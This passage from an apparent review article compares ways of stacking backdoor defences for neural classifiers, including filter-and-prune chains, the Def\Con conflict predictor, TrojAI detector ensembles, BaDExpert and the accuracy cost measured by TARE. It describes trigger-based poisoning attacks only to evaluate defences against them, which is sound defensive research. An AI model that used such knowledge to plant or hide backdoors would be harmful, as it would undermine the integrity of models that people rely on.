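Every attack success rate on the face models is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that Milakovic tested each model on only ten triggered images. She added the sunglasses by hand with an online tool, which could explain the small number. With ten images, an observed rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. On the smaller face set with green sunglasses, the attack success rate was 20% after the chain and 30% after fine-pruning, a difference of one image.

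The traffic-sign tests were larger. Nearly all their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 270, so there were probably 270 triggered images. The gap between the two orders for the small yellow square, 63.0% against 97.8%, is far too large to come from the choice of test images.

The result could still come from chance variation in the training run. Milakovic reports one result for each model and treatment and mentions no repeated runs. Attack success varied widely across the repeated runs of Abad and colleagues, so single results can mislead even with a large test set. The order effect on the signs is more credible than any one figure because it has the same direction in five of the six models and is a tie in the sixth. However, the models share a data set, a network design and a pair of classes, so they are not independent tests.

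Milakovic also tried fine-pruning on two layers and, in the chains, used whichever worked better for each data set. She could compare the layers because she knew the triggers. This favours both fine-pruning alone and the chains, so it doesn't make the comparison between them unfair. But a real defender might choose the worse layer. On the YouTube faces with black sunglasses, for example, pruning the last convolutional layer left the attack success rate at 90%, compared with 60% for the layer before it.

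All ten attacks add a fixed, visible mark to each poisoned image and give it a false label. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either order would work against blended, input-specific or clean-label attacks.

### Aligned and conflicting defences

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, give a more general account of how one defence can interfere with another. They consider model owners who want to protect against several risks at once, such as backdoors, model theft, leaks of private training data and unfair treatment of a group. Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of work, so they look for a way to predict which ones will be effective.

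They call two defences aligned if they do not interfere with each other, if the earlier one reduces the risk that the later one addresses, or if the earlier one already provides the later one's protection. Two defences conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes, or if the later one overrides the earlier one's changes.

Watermarking is a clear example of the first kind of conflict. An owner can plant a harmless backdoor in a model and later use its trigger to prove that a stolen copy is theirs. A defence that removes backdoors may remove this one too. On small clothing pictures, the watermark worked on 99.9% of the marked images before any other defence and on 10.2% after fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning left it at 71.3% on the clothing pictures but removed it completely from a model that estimated people's ages from their faces.

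Their method for predicting conflicts, Def\Con, asks up to four questions about an earlier and a later defence:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole data set? If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only particular examples or outputs, or nothing at all, predict alignment.
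3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor? If not, predict alignment.
4. Does the later defence protect against that weakness? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict alignment.

Duddu and colleagues compared these predictions with a simpler rule that two defences work together exactly when they act at different stages. They scored both with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on aligned pairs and the accuracy on conflicting pairs. On eight pairs from earlier studies, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 new pairs, which they tested on two image data sets with five runs each, Def\Con scored 81% and the simpler rule 36%. Adjusting the settings then resolved one of the three conflicts Def\Con missed, which raised Def\Con's score to 86%.

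These scores are based on few conflicts. Before the adjustment, Def\Con identified all 22 aligned pairs among the 30 new ones and five of the eight conflicts. In all five, however, a backdoor removal followed a backdoor-based watermark, which is almost a conflict by definition. None of the 30 pairs fell under the branch of question 2 that predicts a conflict, where a later defence overrides an earlier one at the same stage. Duddu and colleagues had excluded ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining them would have needed non-standard procedures.

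One of the conflicts that Def\Con missed is between adversarial training and pruning. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to mislead it. Pruning a network trained this way cut its accuracy on attacked clothing pictures from 76.6% to 46.0%, and on attacked faces from 37.4% to zero. No setting that the researchers tried resolved the conflict. Def\Con had predicted alignment because the two defences act at different stages and adversarial training does not rely on a weakness. But pruning changes the whole model, so it can override an earlier defence from any stage.

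Overriding also occurred when Milakovic pruned first, because retraining on poisoned data undid the repair. Def\Con's questions would probably not have predicted this. Def\Con assumes that defences follow the normal order of training, but filtering after pruning goes back to an earlier stage. It also asks only whether the later defence removes something that the earlier one relies on. Here the earlier defence, pruning, had removed some of the traces of the backdoor that the later one, the filter, needed.

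Def\Con has not been tested on such cases. Duddu and colleagues left out data filters because they did not consider them robust, and the pairing of fine-tuning with pruning because both serve the same purpose. The study therefore offers useful terms for describing stacked backdoor defences but does not measure how well those combinations work.

### An order chosen to avoid a conflict

Adversarial training can also conflict with removing a backdoor. *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) cites work by Weng and colleagues in which adversarial training on poisoned data improved resistance to adversarial examples but raised the backdoor's attack success rate. A conspicuous trigger keeps working when the image changes slightly, so the network learns it as a reliable feature.

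Zhao and Wressnegger found in tests on CIFAR-10 that whether adversarial training stops a backdoor attack depends on the trigger. At the usual strength, it suppressed the blended attack and WaNet, whose triggers are faint and easily disturbed by small changes. It did not stop BadNets or a Trojan attack, both of which use a fixed patch.

One combined defence filters the data before adversarial training to deal with patch triggers. The defender first trains an ordinary network on all the data, then makes small adversarial changes to every training image. These changes flip the network's predictions for most clean images and most images with faint triggers, but not for images with a patch, because the patch keeps the prediction in the target class. The defender discards the images whose predictions did not flip and trains a new network adversarially on the rest.

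The filter misses the blended and WaNet images, but adversarial training can handle those. The filter doesn't have to find every patch, because adversarial training also suppresses patch backdoors when only a few poisoned images remain. Zhao and Wressnegger report that the method reduced attack success more than other training-time defences did across seven attacks, three network designs and three data sets, though they were testing their own method.

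The reverse order would probably fail for the same reason as in Milakovic's experiment. The filter needs an ordinary network, where small changes easily disturb predictions on clean images but not on patched ones. After adversarial training, the network would resist small changes on many clean images too, so the filter would be much less able to tell them from patched ones.

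## Several detectors judging the same model or input

The order in which detectors run does not matter in an ensemble, because each one examines the same unaltered model or input. The defender mainly has to decide how to combine their results.

### Ways to merge verdicts

The simplest rule is to flag a model or input if any detector flags it. This suits detectors that look for different triggers. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes running two trigger-reconstruction searches in parallel. One looks for a patch that replaces pixels, as Wang and colleagues' method does, and the other looks for a small pattern added to the pixels.

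The models in Xiang and colleagues' main tests have only two classes. Wang and colleagues' outlier test can't work on such models because it compares each class with many others, so Xiang and colleagues judge each class on its own. They find a very small change that flips the prediction for one clean image, then measure the share of other images in the same class that it also flips. In a clean model such a change rarely works on other images, whereas a backdoor trigger works on nearly all of them. They report a backdoor if the average share is above one half.

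On 145 clean models, the search for added patterns gave no false alarms and the search for patches gave 14, so the pair would have wrongly flagged 9.7% of them under the any-alarm rule. On backdoored models, the search for added patterns caught 136 of 145 and the search for patches caught 103 of 105, but each search was tested only on the type of trigger it was designed for. The pair would have caught at least as many. However, the patch search might also have caught many of the added patterns, so the tests don't show how much a second search adds.

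Requiring all detectors to agree would have removed all 14 false alarms. It would also have let a patch backdoor through whenever the search for added patterns missed it, which defeats the purpose of running two specialised searches. Requiring agreement makes more sense when the detectors look for the same attacks and false alarms are a serious problem.

A weighted vote lies between these extremes. Let Xᵢ be +1 if detector i flags the model and −1 if it does not, and let wᵢ be that detector's weight. The defender calculates

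D = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

and raises the alarm if D is above zero. With equal weights this is a majority vote, in which weak detectors can overrule a strong one. Suppose one detector is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the defender would do better to use the strong detector alone. If clean and backdoored models are equally common and each detector is equally accurate on both, the best weight for a detector with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). That gives 2.20 for the strong detector and 0.41 for each weak one. The strong detector then always decides, and accuracy stays at 90%.

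The defender can also train a second model on the detectors' scores, a method known as stacking. The second model learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each detector, and it can learn to ignore one that repeats another. But the defender needs to have labelled examples, and the second model may overfit to them.

Reese and colleagues took the idea partly from network security. They cite an intrusion detector that stacked a support vector machine (a standard classification method) with a second classifier and reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the support vector machine alone. They don't give the second classifier's accuracy alone, so the support vector machine may have been the weaker of the two.

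### Condorcet's jury argument

To explain why several weak detectors might make a strong one, Reese and colleagues turn to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A jury chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each juror is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. For an odd number of jurors n, the probability that the majority is right is

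P(n) = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. With p = 0.7, three jurors are right 78.4% of the time and eleven are right 92.2% of the time. The probability approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, adding jurors makes the verdict worse.

The argument for majority voting depends on the detectors' errors being independent. Suppose three quarters of models are easy to judge and each detector is right about 90% of them, while the rest are hard and each detector is right about only 10%. Each detector is then right 70% of the time overall. Even if errors are independent within each group, a majority vote of three detectors is right only 73.6% of the time, and a vote of eleven 75.0%. Adding more detectors can't raise accuracy above 75%, because the majority is already right about nearly all the easy models and wrong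 about nearly all the hard ones. An attack that is hard for most detectors to catch would have this effect.

Reese and colleagues apply the theorem more optimistically, expecting the probability of detecting a backdoor to approach one with enough detectors. They note that detectors differ in competence and cite an extension by Romaniega Sancho that allows for this with suitable weights. But the defender has to estimate those weights from data, and differing competence is a smaller problem than shared errors.

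The makeup of their own jury is a reason to expect such errors. They counted every submission to the TrojAI competition as a separate detector, including successive versions from the same team. In one round, the five best submissions on the test data all came from one team, and five versions of a detector are unlikely to be as useful as five independent jurors.

### Nine rounds of the TrojAI competition

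In each round of the competition, the organisers built a large set of clean and backdoored models, usually about half of each, and split it into training, test and held-out models. Teams received the training models and used them to develop detectors. The organisers ran each submission on the test models and published its score, which a team could use to improve its next attempt. No team had access to the held-out models. Rounds 1 to 4 used image classifiers, and rounds 5 to 9 used text models.

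The detectors give each model a probability of containing a backdoor, and the organisers scored them by cross-entropy loss. If p is the detector's probability and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the loss is

loss = −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

averaged over all models. Lower is better. For a backdoored model, a detector loses 0.105 if it answers 0.9 and 2.303 if it answers 0.1. A detector that answered 0.5 every time would average 0.693. The measure punishes confident mistakes heavily. At a probability of 10⁻¹², the lower limit that Reese and colleagues set for the detectors' scores, missing one backdoored model costs 27.6, enough to add 0.19 to the average over 144 models.

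In each round, they merged the 5 to 20 detectors whose loss on the test models was below 0.44, reusing the existing scores instead of rerunning the detectors. The first merging method was LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which drops some detectors by setting their weights to zero. The second compressed the scores into fewer numbers and fitted a support vector machine (SVM) to them, so every detector kept some influence.

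| Round and task | Test: best single detector | Test: better ensemble | Held-out: best single detector | Held-out: LASSO | Held-out: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, images | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
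| 6, sentiment of reviews | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, finding names in text | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, answering questions | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, all three text tasks | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble had the lowest loss in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7) on the held-out models. In round 1 its lead was just 0.004. Two of the ensembles did worse on held-out models than a detector that always output 0.5.

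The test results are probably weak evidence of how well merging works. Reese and colleagues do not name a separate set of models for fitting the LASSO and SVM weights, and in their conclusions they call the data on which the ensembles did well "training data". In a second ensemble study in the same report, they fitted the merging models on the test models. If they did the same in the nine-round study, the test scores come from the same models used to fit the ensembles, and only the held-out columns give a fair comparison.

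Even those columns are slightly unfair to the ensembles, because they use the single detector that turned out best on the held-out models, whereas a defender would have had to choose one by its test results. Both ensembles beat the detector chosen by test results in the same five rounds, but they did enough worse in the other four to cancel the gain. Averaged over all nine rounds, that detector's held-out loss was about 0.333, compared with 0.338 for the LASSO ensemble and 0.353 for the SVM ensemble. One of the nine losses behind the 0.333 has to be worked out from a published average.

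Reese and colleagues also compare how much each method's loss changed between the test and held-out models. The average change was 13.8% for the best single detectors, 51.2% for LASSO and 59.9% for the SVM. They conclude that single detectors are currently more reliable.

These percentages exaggerate the difference in two ways. They count improvements as well as deteriorations, so LASSO's improvement from 0.274 to 0.221 in round 1 makes it look less reliable. The same increase in loss is also a larger percentage when the starting loss is low. In round 5 the SVM's loss rose by 106%, from 0.087 to 0.179, but was still well below the best single detector's 0.241.

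The written discussion of the results also does not match the published figures. It lists round 6 among the rounds in which both ensembles beat the single detectors on held-out models, but two single detectors, with losses of 0.296 and 0.305, beat both ensembles in that round. This weakens the suggestion that merging works especially well for sentiment classifiers, because that suggestion rests on only two rounds, one of which is round 6.

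### Why the ensembles did worse on new models

Reese and colleagues believe that the merging models overfitted, meaning that they learned accidental features of the data used to fit them. Their evidence is that the results changed more between test and held-out models for the SVM than for LASSO, which is simpler. This evidence is weak, since LASSO produced the worst held-out result of all in round 2, but overfitting is a plausible explanation if the weights came from the test models.

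The ensembles lost in exactly the four rounds where the detector that did best on the test models did much worse on the held-out ones, its loss rising by between 16% and 42%. In the other five rounds, that detector's loss rose by at most 8%, and in two it fell. The held-out models in the four bad rounds may have differed from the test models, or the teams may have tuned their submissions too closely to the published scores. Either way, weights that suited the test models would no longer have suited the held-out ones. Some held-out scores were also missing in rounds 1, 2 and 9, which may have affected the results in two of the four bad rounds.

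The other part of the explanation is that the detectors were too similar. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from about 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models, and in every round at least one pair had a correlation above 0.95. Reese and colleagues argue that merging such detectors can amplify their errors.

These correlations don't measure how often detectors miss the same backdoors, because two good detectors will agree mostly when both are right. Suppose half of the models are backdoored and two detectors each judge 90% of the backdoored models and 90% of the clean ones correctly, with independent errors. Their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64, which rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy. The TrojAI figures therefore shouldn't be used in the earlier formula for joint misses. Correlating the detectors' scores on backdoored models alone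 would come closer to measuring how often they miss the same ones.

The correlations also don't explain which rounds went badly. Both ensembles lost in round 6, which had the lowest average correlations, and won easily in round 7, which had some of the highest.

### Mixing detectors from different teams

The second TrojAI study reached a more favourable conclusion with a different merging method, the random forest. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the detectors' scores, such as whether a certain detector gave the model more than 0.5, and outputs a probability. A single tree easily overfits, so a random forest averages the outputs of many trees, here 1,024, each fitted to a different random sample of the models.

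Forests suited these detectors because a tree only compares scores with thresholds, so it can use detectors that give few distinct scores alongside those that give many. One team's detectors gave two or three different scores, another's gave between 5 and 12, and a third's usually gave every model a different score. The researchers fitted the forests on the test models and evaluated them on the held-out models from rounds 3 and 6.

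They also looked for smaller ensembles that did as well as the full set. They first grouped detectors that ranked the models in similar ways and took the best from each group. They then removed any detector whose scores they could shuffle at random without much loss of accuracy. In round 3, this left only one detector from the team with the two- or three-valued scores, so they tried adding two more and kept one. They made all these choices using only the test models.

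The table gives the loss on held-out models, with the number of detectors in brackets. The last three rows repeat results from the nine-round study.

| What was merged | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, all eligible detectors | 0.148 (17) | 0.203 (7) |
| Forest, selected detectors from several teams | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Forest, Team A only | 0.295 (5) | none eligible |
| Forest, Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
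| Forest, Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| LASSO ensemble | 0.171 (17) | 0.343 (7) |
| SVM ensemble | 0.232 (17) | 0.337 (7) |

Combining detectors from different teams helped more than adding detectors from the same team. In round 3, five detectors from three teams did much better than nine from Team B. In round 6, four detectors from two teams did better than four from Team B, although Team C's detectors were weak on their own. A detector from another team can be useful even if it is less accurate, presumably because it makes different mistakes.

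To check how stable the results were, the researchers repeated the procedure 1,000 times, using a random three quarters of the models each time. The forest with all detectors had an average loss 0.081 to 0.084 lower than Team B's forest in round 3, and 0.055 to 0.061 lower in round 6. These narrow ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over repeated samples of the same models, so they do not measure how much the advantage would vary in another round.

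The smaller ensemble in round 6 had a slightly worse average than the full set but fewer bad results. Its highest loss in the 1,000 repetitions was 0.327, compared with 0.499 for the full set.

The two studies' results differ partly because the nine-round study compares ensembles with the best single detector, while the forest study compares mixed ensembles with ensembles from one team. Another reason is that the forest study covers only two of the nine rounds, and the simpler ensembles had already beaten the best single detector in one of them.

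Round 6 is more informative because both studies used the same seven eligible detectors and the same held-out models. LASSO and the SVM did worse than the best single detector, but the forest's loss was 31% lower than that detector's, so the merging method must explain at least part of the disagreement. A forest averages proportions observed in its trees, so it always gives a probability between 0 and 1, and seldom an extreme one. The other two methods can produce scores outside that range, and cross-entropy is high when an extreme score is wrong. It is unknown whether a forest would also have done better in rounds 2, 8 and 9.

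To copy the forest, a defender would need many models already known to be clean or backdoored. The researchers had 288 for round 3 and 480 for round 6, all built for the competition. An organisation checking a single purchased model will rarely have such a collection. The results also come from image classifiers and fairly small text models, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models.

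### Pairing a backdoor expert with a repaired model

A detector of triggered inputs does not need labelled backdoored models if it uses a fixed merging rule. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) makes two altered copies of the suspect model and compares their responses to each input. The defender needs the model's weights and a small clean sample, by default 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

To make the first copy, the backdoor expert, the defender gives every clean image a wrong label and trains the copy on these images for one pass, with very small adjustments to the weights. Across 12 attacks, this lowered the copy's accuracy on clean images by roughly 50 percentage points, but it still responded to the trigger, and the attack success rate hardly changed. Making the adjustments ten times larger could erase the backdoor as well.

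The second copy is a repaired model. The defender fine-tunes it on the same images with correct labels and much larger adjustments, which weakens the backdoor but preserves most of the model's ordinary ability.

When an input arrives, the original model predicts a class. The defender then looks up the probability that each copy gives to that class and calculates

score = probability from the repaired model / probability from the backdoor expert

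Suppose the original model predicts "dog". If the input carries a trigger, the expert might give "dog" a probability of 0.95 and the repaired model 0.05, for a score of about 0.05. For a real picture of a dog, the values might be 0.10 and 0.90, for a score of 9. The defender rejects inputs with low scores and can choose a threshold that rejects, for example, 1% of the images in the clean sample.

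By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio would be the best possible test at any given false alarm rate if each copy's probabilities were accurate for its own kind of input. Xie and colleagues say they can't guarantee this accuracy, and their experiments used a modified score that fits the observed probabilities better.

They tested the pair and eight other defences against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as stopped if its success rate fell below 20%. The last column counts only attacks stopped with a loss of at most 5 percentage points in clean accuracy, treating wrongly rejected clean images as errors.

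| Defence | Attacks not stopped | Average loss of clean accuracy | Attacks covered with a loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 9 of 12 | 11.1 points | 0 of 12 |
| STRIP | 8 of 12 | 9.3 points | 0 of 12 |
| MOTH (reconstructs triggers, then retrains) | 6 of 12 | 2.3 points | 6 of 12 |
| Wang and colleagues' trigger reconstruction, with unlearning | 5 of 12 | 0.4 points | 7 of 12 |
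| SCALE-UP (brightens the image and checks the prediction) | 4 of 12 | 15.7 points | 0 of 12 |
| Activation clustering, adapted to inputs | 3 of 12 | 0.9 points | 9 of 12 |
| Frequency (looks for traces of triggers in fine detail) | 2 of 12 | 3.0 points | 10 of 12 |
| NAD | 1 of 12 | 7.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| BaDExpert | 0 of 12 | 0.9 points | 12 of 12 |

The input-aware attack had the highest success rate against BaDExpert, 16.3%, so BaDExpert would cover 11 attacks if the ceiling were 15%. Its false alarm rate was 1%, while STRIP's was 10%. The other detectors had their own thresholds, so the table does not compare them at equal false alarm rates, but STRIP's poor result can't be due to a stricter limit on false alarms. The pruning result may understate how well fine-pruning works, because Xie and colleagues call their method fine-pruning but describe no fine-tuning after the pruning.

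The detectors rank similarly by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. BaDExpert averaged 99.0%, and the best of the other four detectors, SCALE-UP, averaged 83.5%. BaDExpert also reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on German traffic signs to 2.0%.

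These comparisons show that BaDExpert is a strong detector, but measuring how much pairing contributes requires testing each copy alone. Against the blended attack, the expert alone had an AUROC of 96.8%, the repaired model alone 96.4%, and the pair 99.2%. Compared with the expert alone, pairing therefore reduced the chance of ranking a clean input as more suspicious than a backdoored one from 3.2% to 0.8%.

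The gain from using the pair depended on the number of clean images. With fewer than 1,000, the repaired model's AUROC fell below 90%, while the expert's stayed near 95%. With 200, the pair's AUROC dropped to about 90%, so the expert alone would apparently have done better.

Xie and colleagues also paired the expert with models that other defences had repaired. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 attacks.

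| Source of the repaired model | Repaired model alone | With the backdoor expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| MOTH | 80.5% | 96.6% |
| Trigger reconstruction with unlearning | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| NAD | 97.0% | 98.8% |

Adding the expert raised the AUROC for 45 of the 48 combinations of attack and repaired model. It fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for the other three, which all used the ISSBA attack.

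However, the repaired model is often the weaker member of the pair, and the large gains for pruning and MOTH mostly reflect the expert's own ability. The fairer comparison is with the expert alone, which Xie and colleagues report only for the blended attack. There the expert scored 96.8% alone, 94.8% when paired with the trigger-reconstruction repair, 88.6% with MOTH and 98.6% with NAD. A failed repair can lower the score further. When pruning left the input-aware backdoor in place, the pair's AUROC for that attack was only 66.6%, because the repaired model's predictions on triggered images still matched the original's.

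## The cost in clean accuracy, discarded data and computing time

Each kind of defence has its own drawback. A filter discards clean training examples along with poisoned ones, and pruning removes capacity that the network uses for ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning on a small sample can erase part of what a network learned from the full training set, though it can also improve a badly trained one. An input detector leaves the model unchanged but rejects some legitimate inputs. A combination can have several of these drawbacks at once, but their total effect is not simply the sum of the separate effects.

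### How the losses combine

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that training clean CIFAR-10 classifiers on 90% of the training data lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points, and training on 75% lowered it by 1.12. A filter that discards a third of the data, as Milakovic's did on the traffic signs, might therefore lower accuracy by a point or two on a data set like CIFAR-10. The loss could be larger if the filter mostly removes unusual examples, because the remaining data may contain nothing similar.

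They also pruned a clean network with 93.6% accuracy and then fine-tuned it on clean data. The table gives the accuracy lost after both steps, in percentage points, with a column for each amount of fine-tuning data as a share of the training set.

| Share of the network pruned | 1% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.83 | 1.79 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 9.02 | 4.63 | 2.37 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 27.83 | 12.33 | 5.60 | 1.10 |

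With enough data, fine-tuning recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to pruning. The last column is unrealistic for most defenders, because someone with a trusted copy of the whole training set could train a new model.

Fine-tuning doesn't recover every kind of loss. Xu and colleagues trained another group of clean models with wrong labels on 1% of the images, which lowered accuracy by 0.38 points. They then applied fine-tuning and two strengths of fine-pruning to these models, to the models trained on less data and to ordinary clean models. The models trained with wrong labels ended only 0.01 to 0.28 points behind the ordinary ones. The models trained on 75% of the data, which had started 1.12 points behind, ended 0.96 to 1.64 points behind. In a chain of defences, the accuracy lost to filtering may therefore last longer than the accuracy lost to pruning.

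In an example with invented numbers, a defender has 50,000 training images, 500 of them poisoned, and a separate trusted sample of 2,500. A filter discards 5,000 training images, including 450 of the poisoned ones. The defender then retrains from scratch, prunes the new network and fine-tunes it on the trusted sample.

| Step | Training images left | Poisoned images left | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy |
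|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50,000 | 500 | 93.0% | |
| Filter and retrain | 45,000 | 50 | 92.2% | −0.8 points |
| Prune | 45,000 | 50 | 88.2% | −4.0 points |
| Fine-tune | 45,000 | 50 | 91.4% | +3.2 points |

The first two steps together lower clean accuracy by 4.8 points, but the last step recovers some of that, so the full chain lowers it by only 1.6. The defender also discards 4,550 clean images. With a smaller trusted sample, the last step would recover less accuracy, even if the filter and the pruning stayed the same.

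If the defender then adds an input detector that rejects 2% of clean inputs, the model's own accuracy stays at 91.4%. But if the detector rejects correctly and incorrectly classified inputs equally often, only 0.98 × 91.4 = 89.6% of clean inputs get a correct answer. How much this matters depends on what happens to rejected inputs. A person could check a rejected photograph in an archive, but there would be no time to check a rejected camera image in a moving car.

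### Comparing with a model that was never poisoned

Papers usually report how much clean accuracy a backdoored model loses when it is repaired. This doesn't show how much a model with no backdoor would lose under the same procedure. Xu and colleagues measure that loss by training a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but without the poison, then applying the same defence to it. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing its contents.

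Xu and colleagues ran most of these tests in BackdoorBench, the software behind Wu and colleagues' benchmark. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues trained the twins with ten poisoned images and used a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time. When they bypassed this restriction and trained twins with no poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

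On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning lowered the average clean accuracy of the twins, which have no backdoor, from 93.71% to 92.66%. A defender who fine-prunes a sound model as a precaution should therefore expect to lose about one percentage point. Testing only the models with a BadNets backdoor would miss this loss, because their average clean accuracy was 91.64% before fine-pruning and about 91.86% after it.

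The table compares the two measurements for seven defences. Each row is an average over eleven training runs, except the trigger reconstruction row, which averages the eight runs where the repair worked.

| Defence | Points lost by the backdoored model | Points lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Trigger reconstruction with unlearning | 1.53 | 1.31 |
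| SAU (unlearns adversarial examples) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| ANP (prunes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights) | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU (another form of adversarial unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Average | 2.34 | 1.98 |

On average, a model with no backdoor lost nearly as much clean accuracy as a backdoored one. The ANP figures make the defence look better than it would in practice, because BackdoorBench chooses how much to prune by looking at the attack success rate on test data, which a defender can't do. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that a defender could follow, the loss for the model with no backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

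The twin's loss, in the second column, is a good measure of the accuracy lost to the procedure itself, but subtracting it from the first column gives only an uncertain estimate of the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. For fine-pruning, the difference is −1.27 points. The backdoored models started about two points below their twins, so they had more accuracy to regain. How much a model regains depends on why it started lower, as the models with wrong labels and the models with less data showed. In tests outside BackdoorBench, the backdoored models behaved more like the models with less data, which did not catch up with the ordinary ones. Those tests don't show how much of the loss in BackdoorBench comes from removing the backdoor, so Xu and colleagues publish the twin's loss next to the usual figure without adjusting either.

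For a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, the twin's loss is often the more useful figure. If p is the probability that the model is backdoored, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a backdoored model

If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, fine-pruning every model lowers clean accuracy by about 1.04 points on average (0.99 × 1.05 − 0.01 × 0.22). The usual figure assumes that every model has a backdoor.

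Running a detector before the repair can reduce this loss of accuracy, because a clean model that raises no alarm is not repaired. Trigger reconstruction works this way in BackdoorBench. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the 11 BadNets twins, and repairing those five lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.71 points, while the other six lost nothing. However, any backdoor the detector misses stays in place.

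Anti-backdoor learning did far worse on clean data than earlier evidence suggested. When Li and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 without poison, accuracy fell by less than a point. In BackdoorBench, it lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by an average of 33 points, and across several attacks it ruined 41 of 50 twins. With no poison to isolate, the method trains the network to misclassify clean images, so a user who applies this chain as a precaution risks losing a working model. Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method and leave it out of their averages.

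### When a repair seems to improve the model

Some published results show clean accuracy rising after a repair. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains in BackdoorBench to an error in how it trains the backdoored models. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which improve the final accuracy. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, the first reduction in the size of the adjustments is scheduled for the end of pass 100, when training stops. These models never get the smaller adjustments, so a defence that fine-tunes them partly finishes their training.

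Changing only this schedule reversed the result. On WaNet twins, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the original schedule and lowered it by 0.78 points under the corrected one. Giving BadNets twins the faulty schedule turned an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. A defender who receives a badly trained model does gain accuracy by fine-tuning it, but that gain is unrelated to removing a backdoor.

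The error mostly does not affect comparisons between defences on the same attack, since every defence starts from the same model. It matters when a paper averages over attacks or says that a defence has no drawbacks. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite the benchmark and found two with such claims that depended on the undertrained models.

### How much clean data the defender has

The size of the trusted sample can affect how much clean accuracy a defence appears to lose more than the choice of defence does. Xu and colleagues pruned 30% of the channels in ten clean CIFAR-10 models and fine-tuned them on samples of different sizes. With 1% of the training data, or 500 images, the models lost 3.79 points of accuracy. The loss fell to 2.17 points with 5% of the data, 1.21 with 20% and 0.28 with all of it. Of the five defence papers they checked for comparison, four reported losses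 between 0.2 and 3.6 points for their own methods and one reported a gain. Sample size alone could produce almost all of that range, so a reported loss is hard to interpret unless the paper also states how much clean data it used.

Fine-tuning without pruning reduced clean accuracy by 0.28 points with 1% of the clean data, by 1.06 points with 10%, and by no measurable amount with all of it. With 1% of the data, it removed the backdoor from none of the ten models, so the small loss of accuracy there is no advantage. With all the data, it removed it from all ten. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from nine of the ten with only 1% of the data, so for fine-pruning the extra data mainly reduced the loss of accuracy.

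### Repairs that did not transfer

Cost comparisons assume that the repair works, but the same repair can work in one laboratory and fail in another. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 1.5% and NAD reduced it to 1.4%. Xu and colleagues built their own BadNets models with the same trigger, target class and amount of clean data for the defender, and ran both repairs with the same learning rate and number of passes. Fine-tuning left a success rate of 37% and NAD left 48%.

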